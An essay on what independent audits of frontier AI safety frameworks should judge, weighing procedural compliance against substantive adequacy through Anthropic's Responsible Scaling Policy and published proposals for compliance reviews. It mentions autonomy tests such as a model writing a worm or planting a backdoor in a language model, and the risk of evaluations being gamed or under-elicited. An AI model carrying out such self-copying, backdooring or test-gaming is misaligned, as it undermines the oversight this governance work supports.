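# Procedural compliance or substantive adequacy: what an AI safety audit should judge

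## The questions an auditor can ask

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage the most severe risks from those models. Each framework states which dangerous abilities the developer will look for, how it will test for them, and what protective measures it will apply if it finds them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems as typical concerns. They report that twelve companies had a published framework in May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies wrote the first frameworks as voluntary promises, but regulation in California, New York and the European Union has since built on them, according to GovAI's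 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

People outside a company cannot easily tell whether it keeps these promises. Board members and employees on other projects often find it no easier, as Homewood and colleagues point out. An independent audit is one remedy, but someone has to decide what the auditor should judge. An audit of procedural compliance judges whether the developer took the steps its framework prescribes. An audit of substantive adequacy judges whether the developer's tests, conclusions and safeguards were good enough for the risk they address.

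### How a safety framework runs

Frameworks differ in detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025), which governs the company's Claude models, is a useful example because it sets out every step from testing to release.

The sequence starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in version 2.2 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test compares what such people could achieve given full access to the model, funding and up to a year of time against what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023.

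Testing has two stages. A preliminary assessment determines whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model meets this standard if it shows a fourfold gain in effective compute (a measure that combines the computation spent on training with improvements in method), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. If it does, a comprehensive assessment follows. Staff map out who might misuse the model and how, and test the relevant skills. They must also take care over elicitation, which means using techniques such as expert prompting and further training to draw out the most a model can do. Because a thief could strip out a model's trained refusals, staff test versions that lack them. Finally, they informally forecast how far results will improve before the next round.

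The company then makes its capability determination, deciding whether the model has reached the threshold. Staff write a report arguing that the threshold is still sufficiently far away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument succeeds. Before deploying the model, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy changes. If the company cannot show that the model is sufficiently far from the threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

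A model past the threshold needs safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour. Version 2.2 requires the company to protect against persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from theft by most non-state attackers. The company argues in a second report that the safeguards meet these standards, and the same two officials rule on it. The company may deploy the model once they approve and a follow-up assessment shows that the model is still far from the next threshold. If the safeguards are not ready, the company may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model or, if the problem is security, delete the weights.

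Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, loosens this sequence. It keeps capability thresholds but attaches them to industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic now explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the overall risk from its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

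### Four questions about the same test

Suppose a developer has tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons and concluded that it falls below the threshold. An auditor can ask four questions about the test and its conclusion.

| Question | What the auditor would look at | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer take the prescribed steps? | Whether staff finished the tests on time, wrote the report and sent it to the officials who decide | Procedural compliance |
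| Did it carry them out competently? | Whether testers removed the trained refusals and gave the model enough attempts | Substantive adequacy |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Whether the scores justify the finding that the model is below the threshold | Substantive adequacy |
| Would the framework, if the developer followed it in full, keep risk acceptably low? | Whether the threshold sits at the right level and the required safeguards would stop a determined group | Framework adequacy |

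A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Whether staff test on time is separate from whether they test well. Careful testers can still reach an unsound conclusion if their biology tasks happen to leave out the stage at which most amateurs fail, because a low score is then weak evidence about the threat. A conclusion based on sloppy testing may still be sound if the model scored so badly that no plausible improvement in technique would have raised its score enough to matter.

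A framework's adequacy depends on its contents, however faithfully the company follows it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, and it committed the company to testing either before or after deployment. A model could therefore have become dangerous in this respect without triggering any mandatory upgrade. The same version excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from its security standard because Anthropic judged that the risks at that level did not warrant protection against them. These may have been sensible priorities, but an auditor who asks only whether the company followed its policy would not assess them.

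Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review. In a compliance review, an independent external party assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, are adequate for mitigating the risks. Their paper deals with compliance reviews, which Anthropic's version 3.4 provides for separately from outside review of the reasoning in its Risk Reports. Their notion of adequacy covers both the framework and its implementation, and so includes the last three rows of the table. One reason to assess the framework separately is that an auditor can judge a capability determination against the threshold the developer chose, but needs some view from outside the framework of how much risk is acceptable to judge the threshold itself.

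Writers also use the word "audit" in different senses. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for voluntary examinations and associate "audit" with legal duties and more formal methods. In the broad sense, an audit is any independent outside examination, whichever of the four questions it answers.

### Anthropic's first year under its policy

A real case shows how the answers to these questions can differ. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy and reported on how well it had followed that version. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes this as the company's first review of its own adherence. No outside auditor took part. The findings, which appear in Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), list four areas in which the company had fallen short of "the full letter" of the requirements. Anthropic judged that all of them posed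 minimal risk.

The simplest breach was a missed deadline. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to evaluate its models every three months, as well as after each fourfold increase in effective compute. The most recent evaluations finished three days late. An auditor who asks whether the prescribed steps were followed can find this breach at once by comparing the dates of the last two rounds.

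Another shortfall concerned the tests for autonomy, which measured whether a model could carry out simpler precursors of copying itself and surviving on its own in the real world. The 2023 policy listed five sample tasks, among them writing a simple computer worm and planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. It called them placeholders that would almost certainly change, but required the board's approval for updates to the policy itself. Anthropic changed the tasks without updating the policy, and later conceded that the text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an update. An auditor of procedure would flag this too, although whether it counts as a breach depends on how one reads the policy. An auditor asking about competence might reach a different conclusion, because Anthropic believed the new tasks were a stronger test of the policy's benchmark, work that takes an expert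 two to eight hours. If that is right, the company may have broken a procedural rule while improving the test.

The remaining two shortfalls are harder to see from the paperwork. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which the tester lets the model answer several times and keeps the best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step before answering. An auditor who checked only whether the evaluations were completed would miss this defect. The auditor would need to ask whether the testers did the work competently, and had grounds to ask because the 2023 policy said that evaluations should use "close to our best" techniques.

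The effect of leaving out repeated attempts can be large. Under the 2023 rules for autonomy tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed at least half the tasks. Take a model with a one in ten chance of success on any attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. With a single try per task, it would pass about 10% of the tasks and look safe. With ten tries, its chance of at least one success on a given task is

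1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so it would pass about 65% of the tasks on average, well over the line. The model is the same in both cases and the determination is the opposite. Anthropic did not say which evaluations lacked which techniques, so the arithmetic illustrates how big such an error could be and does not show that one occurred. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said that its internal Capability Report disclosed the limitations. Whether its conclusions survived the weaker testing is a matter for the question about evidence, and an outsider would need the report and the results to answer it.

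The last shortfall concerned a safety margin. The 2023 policy aimed to have its tests give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. Testing took place at every fourfold increase. If a model trained with effective compute C narrowly avoided the warning, the next test would come at 4C, and the danger should not arrive before 6C. The scheme only works if the sixfold figure is roughly right. If the real margin were threefold, a model could become dangerous at 3C, before the next test.

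Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish this buffer. It explained that existing techniques could not predict this confidently, and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. An auditor of procedure who understood the tests might notice that no document derived the sixfold margin. The question about evidence is whether the observations and rough predictions were enough to show a safe distance. The episode also raises doubts about the framework, because part of its safety argument depended on a quantity that nobody knew how to measure. Anthropic responded by changing the framework, replacing the figure with informal forecasts in the next version.

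Of these four findings, the late date is the easiest to establish. An auditor needs no access to the model or knowledge of machine learning to check it, and the company could hardly dispute it. It may also matter least. Three days is about 3% of the interval, which was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools that build up over months. Anthropic also said that its staff used the extra days to improve elicitation. It later lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. These explanations come from the company and serve its interests. A developer that was habitually late, or that released a new model while tests were overdue, should be judged more harshly. But a three-day delay seems unlikely to hide a dangerous model, whereas weak elicitation or a safety margin that doesn't exist could.

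### How the wording of a promise moves the line

If the 2023 policy had included the rule "every evaluation shall include ten attempts per task", an auditor checking only procedure would have caught the missing attempts. The boundary between compliance and adequacy therefore depends partly on the audit criteria, the standard against which an auditor compares the evidence. When the criteria come from the developer's own framework, the developer's wording determines which problems a compliance check can catch.

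An auditor cannot check compliance with some terms without judging the substance of what the company did. The change log in Anthropic's version 2.2 restates the company's central commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models unless it has implemented "adequate safeguards". To check whether the company kept that promise, an auditor has to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The body of the document has many similar terms. The company must make a "compelling case" that it has mapped the main threats, its tests must provide "strong evidence", and it must fix security failures "promptly enough".

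An auditor who wants to judge only procedure can read such a promise narrowly and check just that the authorised officials declared the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's policies give this reading some support. Under version 2.2, where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive. Under version 3.4, the same two people make the "ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". On the narrow reading, their signatures are enough for compliance, even if the assessment is poor. The 2023 policy supports a broader reading. In it, Anthropic wrote that complying with the higher safety levels was "not just a procedural matter" and might require experts to try, and fail, to get a model to help cause a catastrophe. A promise to run that exercise would not be enough, so an auditor following that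 text would have to look at results.

Over three years the company's wording has moved away from things an auditor can count. The 2023 version specified ten tries, half the tasks, three months and a sixfold buffer. The October 2024 revision replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that the model is sufficiently far from the threshold. By 2026 the recommendations called for developers to make a "strong argument" that risk is contained, and Anthropic acknowledged that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The company had a fair reason for the change, since tests fixed in advance can miss new risks and go out of date. But an auditor can now learn less than in 2023 by only checking whether the company followed the required steps.

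Vague commitments are also hard to audit. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first framework, in which the company described its risk thresholds as "speculative". They warn that reviews of vague commitments can turn into box-ticking, because almost any behaviour would comply. A reviewer may also have to report that it cannot determine compliance.

Homewood and colleagues' main solution is to translate commitments into controls before the review begins. A control is a specific, checkable step that puts a commitment into practice. For example, one objective is that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe, should remain accurate after release. Five controls support this objective, including assigning two named employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The auditor marks each control yes or no. This makes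 the audit much more definite, but someone must still judge whether the five controls are enough to keep the safety case accurate. In their scheme, the developer or a firm it hires makes that judgement. An auditor could mark all five controls yes without assessing whether they were the right ones, and the safety case could still be wrong.

### What an audit judges and how sure it can be

Auditors can answer any of the four questions with more or less confidence, which they express as a level of assurance. That level depends largely on the evidence. Homewood and colleagues rank the sources a reviewer can use, from organisation charts and board minutes, through internal records and staff interviews, to system logs and direct tests of the models. Board minutes alone give limited assurance that a company did what it promised. Technical evidence gives the most assurance but carries greater risks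 to security and confidentiality.

An audit's depth is separate from its breadth, so an audit of either procedure or adequacy can be thorough or superficial. An auditor could spend weeks in a developer's logs and establish almost beyond doubt that every test ran on the day the framework required, without forming any opinion on whether the tests were good. Another could read a published summary in an afternoon and offer a tentative opinion that the evidence does not support the developer's conclusion. Those who want audits of procedure and those who want audits of adequacy disagree about which questions the auditor should answer.

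## The case for checking procedure only

Section 7.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the plainest statement of the narrower position. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic had used the same words in version 2.0, in October 2024. It expected to revise the list of commitments under review because nobody had yet reviewed a policy of this kind, and it promised to run internal reviews more often. Homewood and colleagues report that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has also committed to commissioning compliance reviews of its framework.

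The public record shows no finished review at Anthropic. If the company had commissioned one a year from October 2024, two would have been due by December 2026. No review appears in Anthropic's log of policy changes up to the entry of May 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still describes the review as something the company will do. A review may have taken place privately, because the clause does not require the company to publish the result or even to announce that a review happened. It is also unclear whether G42 has completed a review, since Homewood and colleagues describe it only as a commitment.

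The outside scrutiny that Anthropic has publicised goes well beyond procedure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), in October 2026 the company gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. They examine Anthropic's models and safety practices and may publish their own assessments of the risks.

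There is no finished example of the narrow audit, so the case for it rests on how it would work and on experience in other industries. Anthropic doesn't explain in the clause why it leaves out outcomes. Its other statements suggest some reasons, and Homewood and colleagues' account of compliance reviews suggests more.

### Three ways to check one promise

An auditor first has to decide how to turn the framework's sentences into something measurable. Homewood and colleagues describe three methods. We can see how they differ by applying them to the informal forecasts of future test results that version 2.2 requires.

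Grading each commitment as written in the framework takes the least work. If the framework promises an "informal forecast", the auditor looks for one and marks a pass or a fail, or uses a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Readers can match each grade to a sentence in the published policy, and nobody has to reword the commitment first. But an "informal forecast" could be a page of estimates or a remark in a meeting, and two auditors might grade the same remark differently.

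A control framework, as in the earlier safety-case example, breaks the commitment into yes-or-no checks, some of which may already be in place. A control for the forecasts might read: "Before the capability decision, the head of evaluations files a dated estimate of each test's score at the next round." Staff must put the controls into practice before the review begins. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls under each objective and notes any deviations and uncertainties. Finance and technology companies commonly use such controls, and some AI developers already do for other purposes. The drawbacks are the effort of writing the controls and the risk that rigid controls will hamper a company when a new danger appears.

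A process-maturity framework grades how well developed a process is. In Homewood and colleagues' example, also about forecasting, a company at the lowest of five levels makes few or no forecasts. At the second level, it has described its process and repeats it, perhaps every quarter. At the third, staff forecast consistently, allow for abilities that emerge unexpectedly, and feed the results into management's decisions. At the fourth, the company tracks its forecasters' accuracy and regularly takes in outside feedback. At the fifth, its forecasters consistently match the best in the field, and the reviewer can recalculate their scores. The company complies if it reaches a level set in advance, often the third.

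The upper levels require the auditor to judge more than procedure. To award the top grade, the auditor has to find out whether the forecasts came true, which means judging the quality of the work. Homewood and colleagues also think that maturity frameworks probably exceed the scope of a compliance review, but their reason is that the company must define several levels when compliance requires only one. Even the most comprehensive of their suggested approaches uses controls instead of maturity levels.

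### A safeguards decision as a list of controls

Section 4.3 of version 2.2 sets out how Anthropic decides whether the safeguards for a model past a capability threshold meet the required standard. It suits this treatment because most of it concerns who does what and in which order. The steps in the table below are Anthropic's, but the controls and evidence are illustrative.

| Step in the policy | Control | Evidence that would prove it |
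|---|---|---|
| Staff compile a Safeguards Report for each required safeguard | Before the decision, the report exists and contains an account of the measures, an argument that they meet the standard, and a recommendation on deployment | The report and its version history, checked for the three parts |
| Staff escalate the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide | Both officials receive the final version and record a decision on it | The email or ticket that carried the report; two dated and signed decisions naming the version |
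| The company shares the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding | Directors and trustees receive the decision, the report and any feedback before the model's release | Delivery receipts and minutes, compared with the release log |
| The company re-approves the safeguards at least annually | A new approval follows within twelve months of the last | Both dated approvals, with the papers that the officials considered the second time |

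To check the first control, the auditor confirms that the report contains an argument. A weak argument passes as easily as a strong one.

The control on sharing the decision needs more care, because the auditor has to compare two times from separate records. If engineers opened access to the model at noon and the directors received the papers at three, the company broke its promise, however good the papers were. A receipt from the board's own document system is better evidence of when the papers arrived than a statement an executive signs afterwards. The control also has to specify which event counts as proceeding, since Anthropic's wording covers further training as well as deployment, and training may resume weeks before customers see anything.

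Even checking the date of an annual re-approval can require judgment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the first model to trigger these stronger safeguards was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The first re-approval would therefore have been due around May 2026. But Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so an auditor would have to decide which version applied before marking the control yes or no.

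The table leaves out one step in section 4.3 because its wording is hard to turn into a check. Anthropic says that "in general" it will seek feedback on the report from experts inside and outside the company, and that on high-stakes issues the two officials "will likely" do so before they decide. The officials could decide such an issue without asking anyone first and still comply with that wording.

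### Design, operation and sampling

A control can fail because of its design or because of how people used it. Its design is effective if the control would achieve its objective whenever people followed it. Its operation is effective if people followed it throughout the period under review.

Suppose a company's only control for informing its board is that an assistant emails the decision to the directors within a week. Even if the assistant never misses a deadline, a model could go on sale before any director hears of it, so the control's design is at fault. Now suppose the release system blocks every launch until the directors confirm receipt, but an engineer with administrator rights overrides the block twice. In this case the design was sound, but the control failed in operation.

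An auditor can assess a control's design by reading it beside the commitment it serves. This takes only limited judgement, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the commitment would keep anyone safe. Assessing the control's operation requires records from the whole period. Anthropic uses the same distinction in the security standard of version 2.2. It says it will plan audits of the security programme's "design and implementation", and expects them to include sampling to test whether controls operate effectively. It also expects independent validation of its threat modelling and attacks by expert testers, both of which concern substance. The company therefore accepts independent judgement of some safeguards, but not as part of the annual compliance review.

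A developer makes few safeguards decisions in a year, so an auditor can examine every one. Other controls leave thousands of records. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic described plans to allow access to model weights only through temporary grants. Each grant would require a prompt on a hardware authentication device, a justification and an employee's approval.

Suppose that 5% of a large set of such grants lack the approval. A grant picked at random is in order with probability 0.95, and *n* grants picked at random are all in order with probability 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one deviation, the auditor needs

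0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

and therefore draws 59 records. The size of the whole set hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 records will do for 5,000 grants or for 50,000. If only 1% of grants deviate, the same confidence takes 299 records.

This check takes little work and provides evidence about routine discipline, but it is poor evidence about rare disasters. If all 59 grants are in order, the auditor can be fairly confident that the deviation rate is below 5%. Among 10,000 grants, almost 500 could still lack approval. A thief may need only one, and a sample of 59 has about a 0.6% chance of including a single bad grant among 10,000. To find it, the auditor would have to search the full log for warning signs, such as an empty approval field. Neither method works if someone reached the weights without going through the system, because that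 access would leave no grant to find.

### What an auditor gains by stopping at procedure

Two auditors who compare the same delivery receipt with the same release log should reach the same answer. If they do not, a third person can work out who made the mistake. This matters because auditors have reasons to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its revenue. A second reader with access to the file can expose a lenient finding about a date more easily than a lenient opinion that safeguards are "adequate", which its author can defend as professional judgement. Checkable findings also protect the developer, which can answer a false accusation with a timestamp. However, agreement between auditors does not establish that a finding is important, as Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 showed.

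Auditors also have no settled science of adequacy to apply. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described AI risk management as "still in its infancy" and warned that early pressure to follow even voluntary standards could be misguided. Developers face the same difficulty with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a developer with full access to its model finds the decision subjective, an outside auditor who disagrees may have little more than a rival opinion to offer, and there is a shortage of people qualified to give one.

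This is a good reason for caution in close cases, but not in every case. An auditor doesn't need a mature science to fault tests that lack basic elicitation techniques, as some of Anthropic's tests did in 2024. Karnofsky responds to the field's immaturity by wanting companies to try out rough practices early, notice what goes wrong and improve them. The same reasoning would allow rough attempts at judging adequacy. Anthropic has taken this approach with its Risk Reports. In version 3.4, it concedes that there are no established organisations or procedures for outside review of these reports, and calls its own effort an experiment. METR had nevertheless reviewed several of the reports by October 2026, according to Infobae.

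An auditor who checks only procedure also stays out of the decision. An auditor who judges substance might tell a developer that its biology tests are too thin and recommend four more. The developer runs them, finds nothing alarming and releases the model. If the same auditor returns a year later to judge whether the testing was adequate, any criticism would partly be criticism of the auditor's own advice. The two officials who approved the release could also reply that the auditor had been satisfied. Under version 2.2, Anthropic gets expert advice separately from the compliance review, by asking outside specialists for input while it develops and conducts its assessments. This leaves responsibility for the decision with the officials who made it.

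This separation is harder to keep in practice. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviewers to recommend improvements too, so a procedural auditor may later examine controls it helped shape. They advise companies to avoid reviewers who also sell them consulting or model evaluations. Yet they also suggest bringing in evaluation firms for their technical knowledge, and developers already hire some of these firms to test their models. An auditor can also judge adequacy after the fact without having approved anything in advance. The auditor is most at risk of becoming a co-author when the developer needs its consent before release.

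A narrower audit also needs less sensitive material. Among the sources a reviewer might use, Homewood and colleagues rate process documents as low in confidentiality, board minutes and approval emails as medium, and evaluation results, system logs and details of a model's architecture as high. Most of the evidence in the table above is rated low or medium. METR's team at Anthropic, by contrast, has company computers, desks and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors, although Infobae reports that customer data, legally privileged material and architecture details remain off limits.

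The difference in access between procedural and substantive audits shrinks as the procedural audit gets more thorough. Testing whether controls operated all year can require access to system logs, and knowing how a company protects itself helps an attacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one of their examples, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One. The precautions they describe include recording which files the auditor opens, limiting each reviewer's access to what the task requires, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

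Checking only procedure also costs less. Reviewers' fees rise with the time they spend, managers and lawyers have to take part, and some expenses are the same however small the review, which burdens smaller developers most. The simplest compliance review needs one large accounting firm, high-level documents and the framework as written. Such firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI, which matters less when the task is to compare dates and signatures. A company can save more by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by running an internal review first. Writing and updating a detailed control framework offsets part of the saving.

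### Pressure to keep promises

People behave differently when they expect someone to check, and this is the benefit most directly relevant to safety. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees who anticipated an audit performed better and became more accountable to colleagues, managers and auditors. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. A board that receives the findings can act on gaps it did not know about.

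The effect may also reach competitors. Some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly in terms of what their rivals have released. A credible report that a rival is keeping its commitments could weaken the case for rushing out an untested model.

The studies behind these claims did not cover AI developers, so the size of the effect in this industry is a guess. Anthropic's experience offers some limited support. After its internal review in 2024, Anthropic said it had started to track gaps in its elicitation systematically, and concluded that it needed a better process for monitoring compliance. Even a company checking itself found something to fix, though only Anthropic has described the fix.

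The pressure an audit puts on a company depends on what follows a bad result. Homewood and colleagues describe three possible responses: carry on regardless, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. A company that carries on regardless has little incentive to fix anything. Timing also matters, because staff may tidy up their practices around a fixed annual date and relax afterwards. If the review comes before a major release, they will be most careful when the risk is greatest, but the company is likely to resist delaying its launch.

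Employees may withhold information from auditors because they fear retaliation, or because a delayed launch would cost them money. They also have a legal motive, since a finding that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could count against it in court. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor of procedure depends less on testimony than one who must reconstruct how people reasoned, because records can show that a signature is missing whatever the staff say. But employees who know that an auditor will read their messages can move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record.

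### Vague promises and sharper ones

The obvious objection to checking only procedure is that it can become box-ticking when commitments are too vague to break. Besides controls, Homewood and colleagues propose rewriting optional clauses as if-then commitments, in which a stated condition triggers a stated action. They give an example from version 2.2, where Anthropic says it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Since the company may also choose not to, no auditor could find a breach of this clause.

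A sharper version might read: "If any biology test score comes within ten percentage points of the warning level, the company will obtain written comments from two outside experts at least seven days before the decision." An auditor can compare the scores with the warning level, look for two sets of comments and check the dates. Some commitments depend on future research, such as Google DeepMind's expectation that its security measures will "evolve substantially". For these, Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company name the sources it will consult, how it will choose new measures and who will be responsible for introducing them. They also suggest that each reviewer list the commitments that were too vague to assess, so that the next version of the framework can improve on them.

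This remedy works well for rules about who must act, when, and whom they must tell, but less well for the judgements those rules involve. The auditor in the example could not say whether ten points is the right margin, whether the two experts knew their subject, or whether anyone took their comments seriously.

Sharper commitments also put more weight on the condition that triggers them. An auditor can check a date or a test score. Often, though, the trigger is that a model has reached a capability threshold, and an auditor who checks only procedure has to accept the developer's determination. This is where a developer has most reason to shade its judgement. GovAI notes, in its account of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy, that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards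 or even a pause. The firmer the required response, the stronger this incentive becomes. An audit confined to procedure could find that the developer had fulfilled every duty that arose, and miss one that never arose because the developer's determination was doubtful.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Karnofsky compares early commitments to a first product release, which a company puts out in rough form and then improves. He suggests that critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them. An auditor of procedure could count the revisions and check for such a list from the documents alone, but would again have to assess substance to judge whether a question has been resolved.

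The procedure for deciding whether a company has met its safeguard requirements matters more as those requirements become more general. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 revision, makes this case for procedural checks and calls for strong third-party auditing. It also objects that Anthropic's procedure is little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

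Even a precise promise binds a company only while it stays in the policy. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn when a model was approaching ASL-4. Any auditor could have checked this if-then commitment. In its March 2025 change log, Anthropic recorded that it would no longer define the next level's evaluations in advance, because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete reported that the policy then in force contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

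An auditor applying the current text would have found no breach of that promise, because the text no longer contained it. The auditor could still have checked how Anthropic removed it. Version 2.2 requires the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company to publish each new version before it takes effect and log the differences. Procedural audits are best at checking evidence like approvals, dates and log entries. These records would show whether Anthropic followed its own rules when it withdrew the promise, but not whether withdrawing it left the public less safe.

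## The case for judging adequacy as well

The main argument for having auditors judge adequacy as well is that checking only whether staff took the promised steps leaves the developer's own decisions unexamined. Before the auditor arrives, the developer has written the framework, chosen the tests and interpreted the results, and the level of risk depends on those decisions.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, because its models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy. An auditor who checked only procedure could have confirmed that the survey took place and that the results reached the decision-makers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes further, because METR obtained the questions. The key question was whether the model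 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if each had put the chance at 40%. Such answers give little support to Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

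### Who chooses the criteria

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against applicable regulations, industry best practices and the company's own policies. Auditors would then judge the company against more than its own framework. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, rather than only validate the company's chosen approach. They warn that without high standards, auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

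They ask auditors to ensure two properties of a test in particular. Construct validity means that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. Suppose a developer measures how well a model can help with biological weapons by asking it multiple-choice questions about pathogens. An auditor who has to use this metric can confirm that the model scored 55%, but one who can choose the metric can also ask whether the questions measure anything beyond textbook knowledge, and can set practical problems instead.

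Brundage and colleagues also worry about "abstraction errors", in which an assessor judges a whole company by examining one part of it. A model can do well on every test and still cause harm if the company uses it internally without monitoring, or if a thief can copy it. They therefore want auditors to examine the company's security and decision-making alongside its models.

Several of these researchers, including Brundage and Homewood, also wrote the paper on compliance reviews, so supporting one kind of audit need not mean opposing the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* states that not all of its co-authors endorse every claim in it.

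Schwab (2026) argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's RAISE Act rewards developers for promising little. The Act makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework but does not require an independent assessment, so a developer that commits to three easy tests has less to fear from a compliance check than one that commits to thirty demanding ones. She compares an auditor who checks only compliance to a detective who checks only whether a suspect's alibi is internally consistent.

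Schwab wants the law to require four kinds of assessment. Auditors would check compliance, repeat the developer's capability evaluations to see whether it had cherry-picked or gamed them, try to defeat the safeguards, and judge whether the framework itself can manage the risks it addresses. She considers this last assessment the most important and the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists. She wants legislators to require it first and regulators to write minimum criteria later.

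Her argument about incentives is plausible, but she offers no example of a developer that weakened its framework to avoid being found non-compliant. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did find revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific. They add that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has adapted its framework sensibly or weakened it.

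Their study also gives the best evidence that the frameworks themselves need examining. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept. If a framework doesn't define one, an auditor can confirm that the company followed the framework without learning how much risk the company took.

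Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, which covers who decides and who checks them, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. On this measure, even the best parts of existing frameworks are weaker on substance than on procedure.

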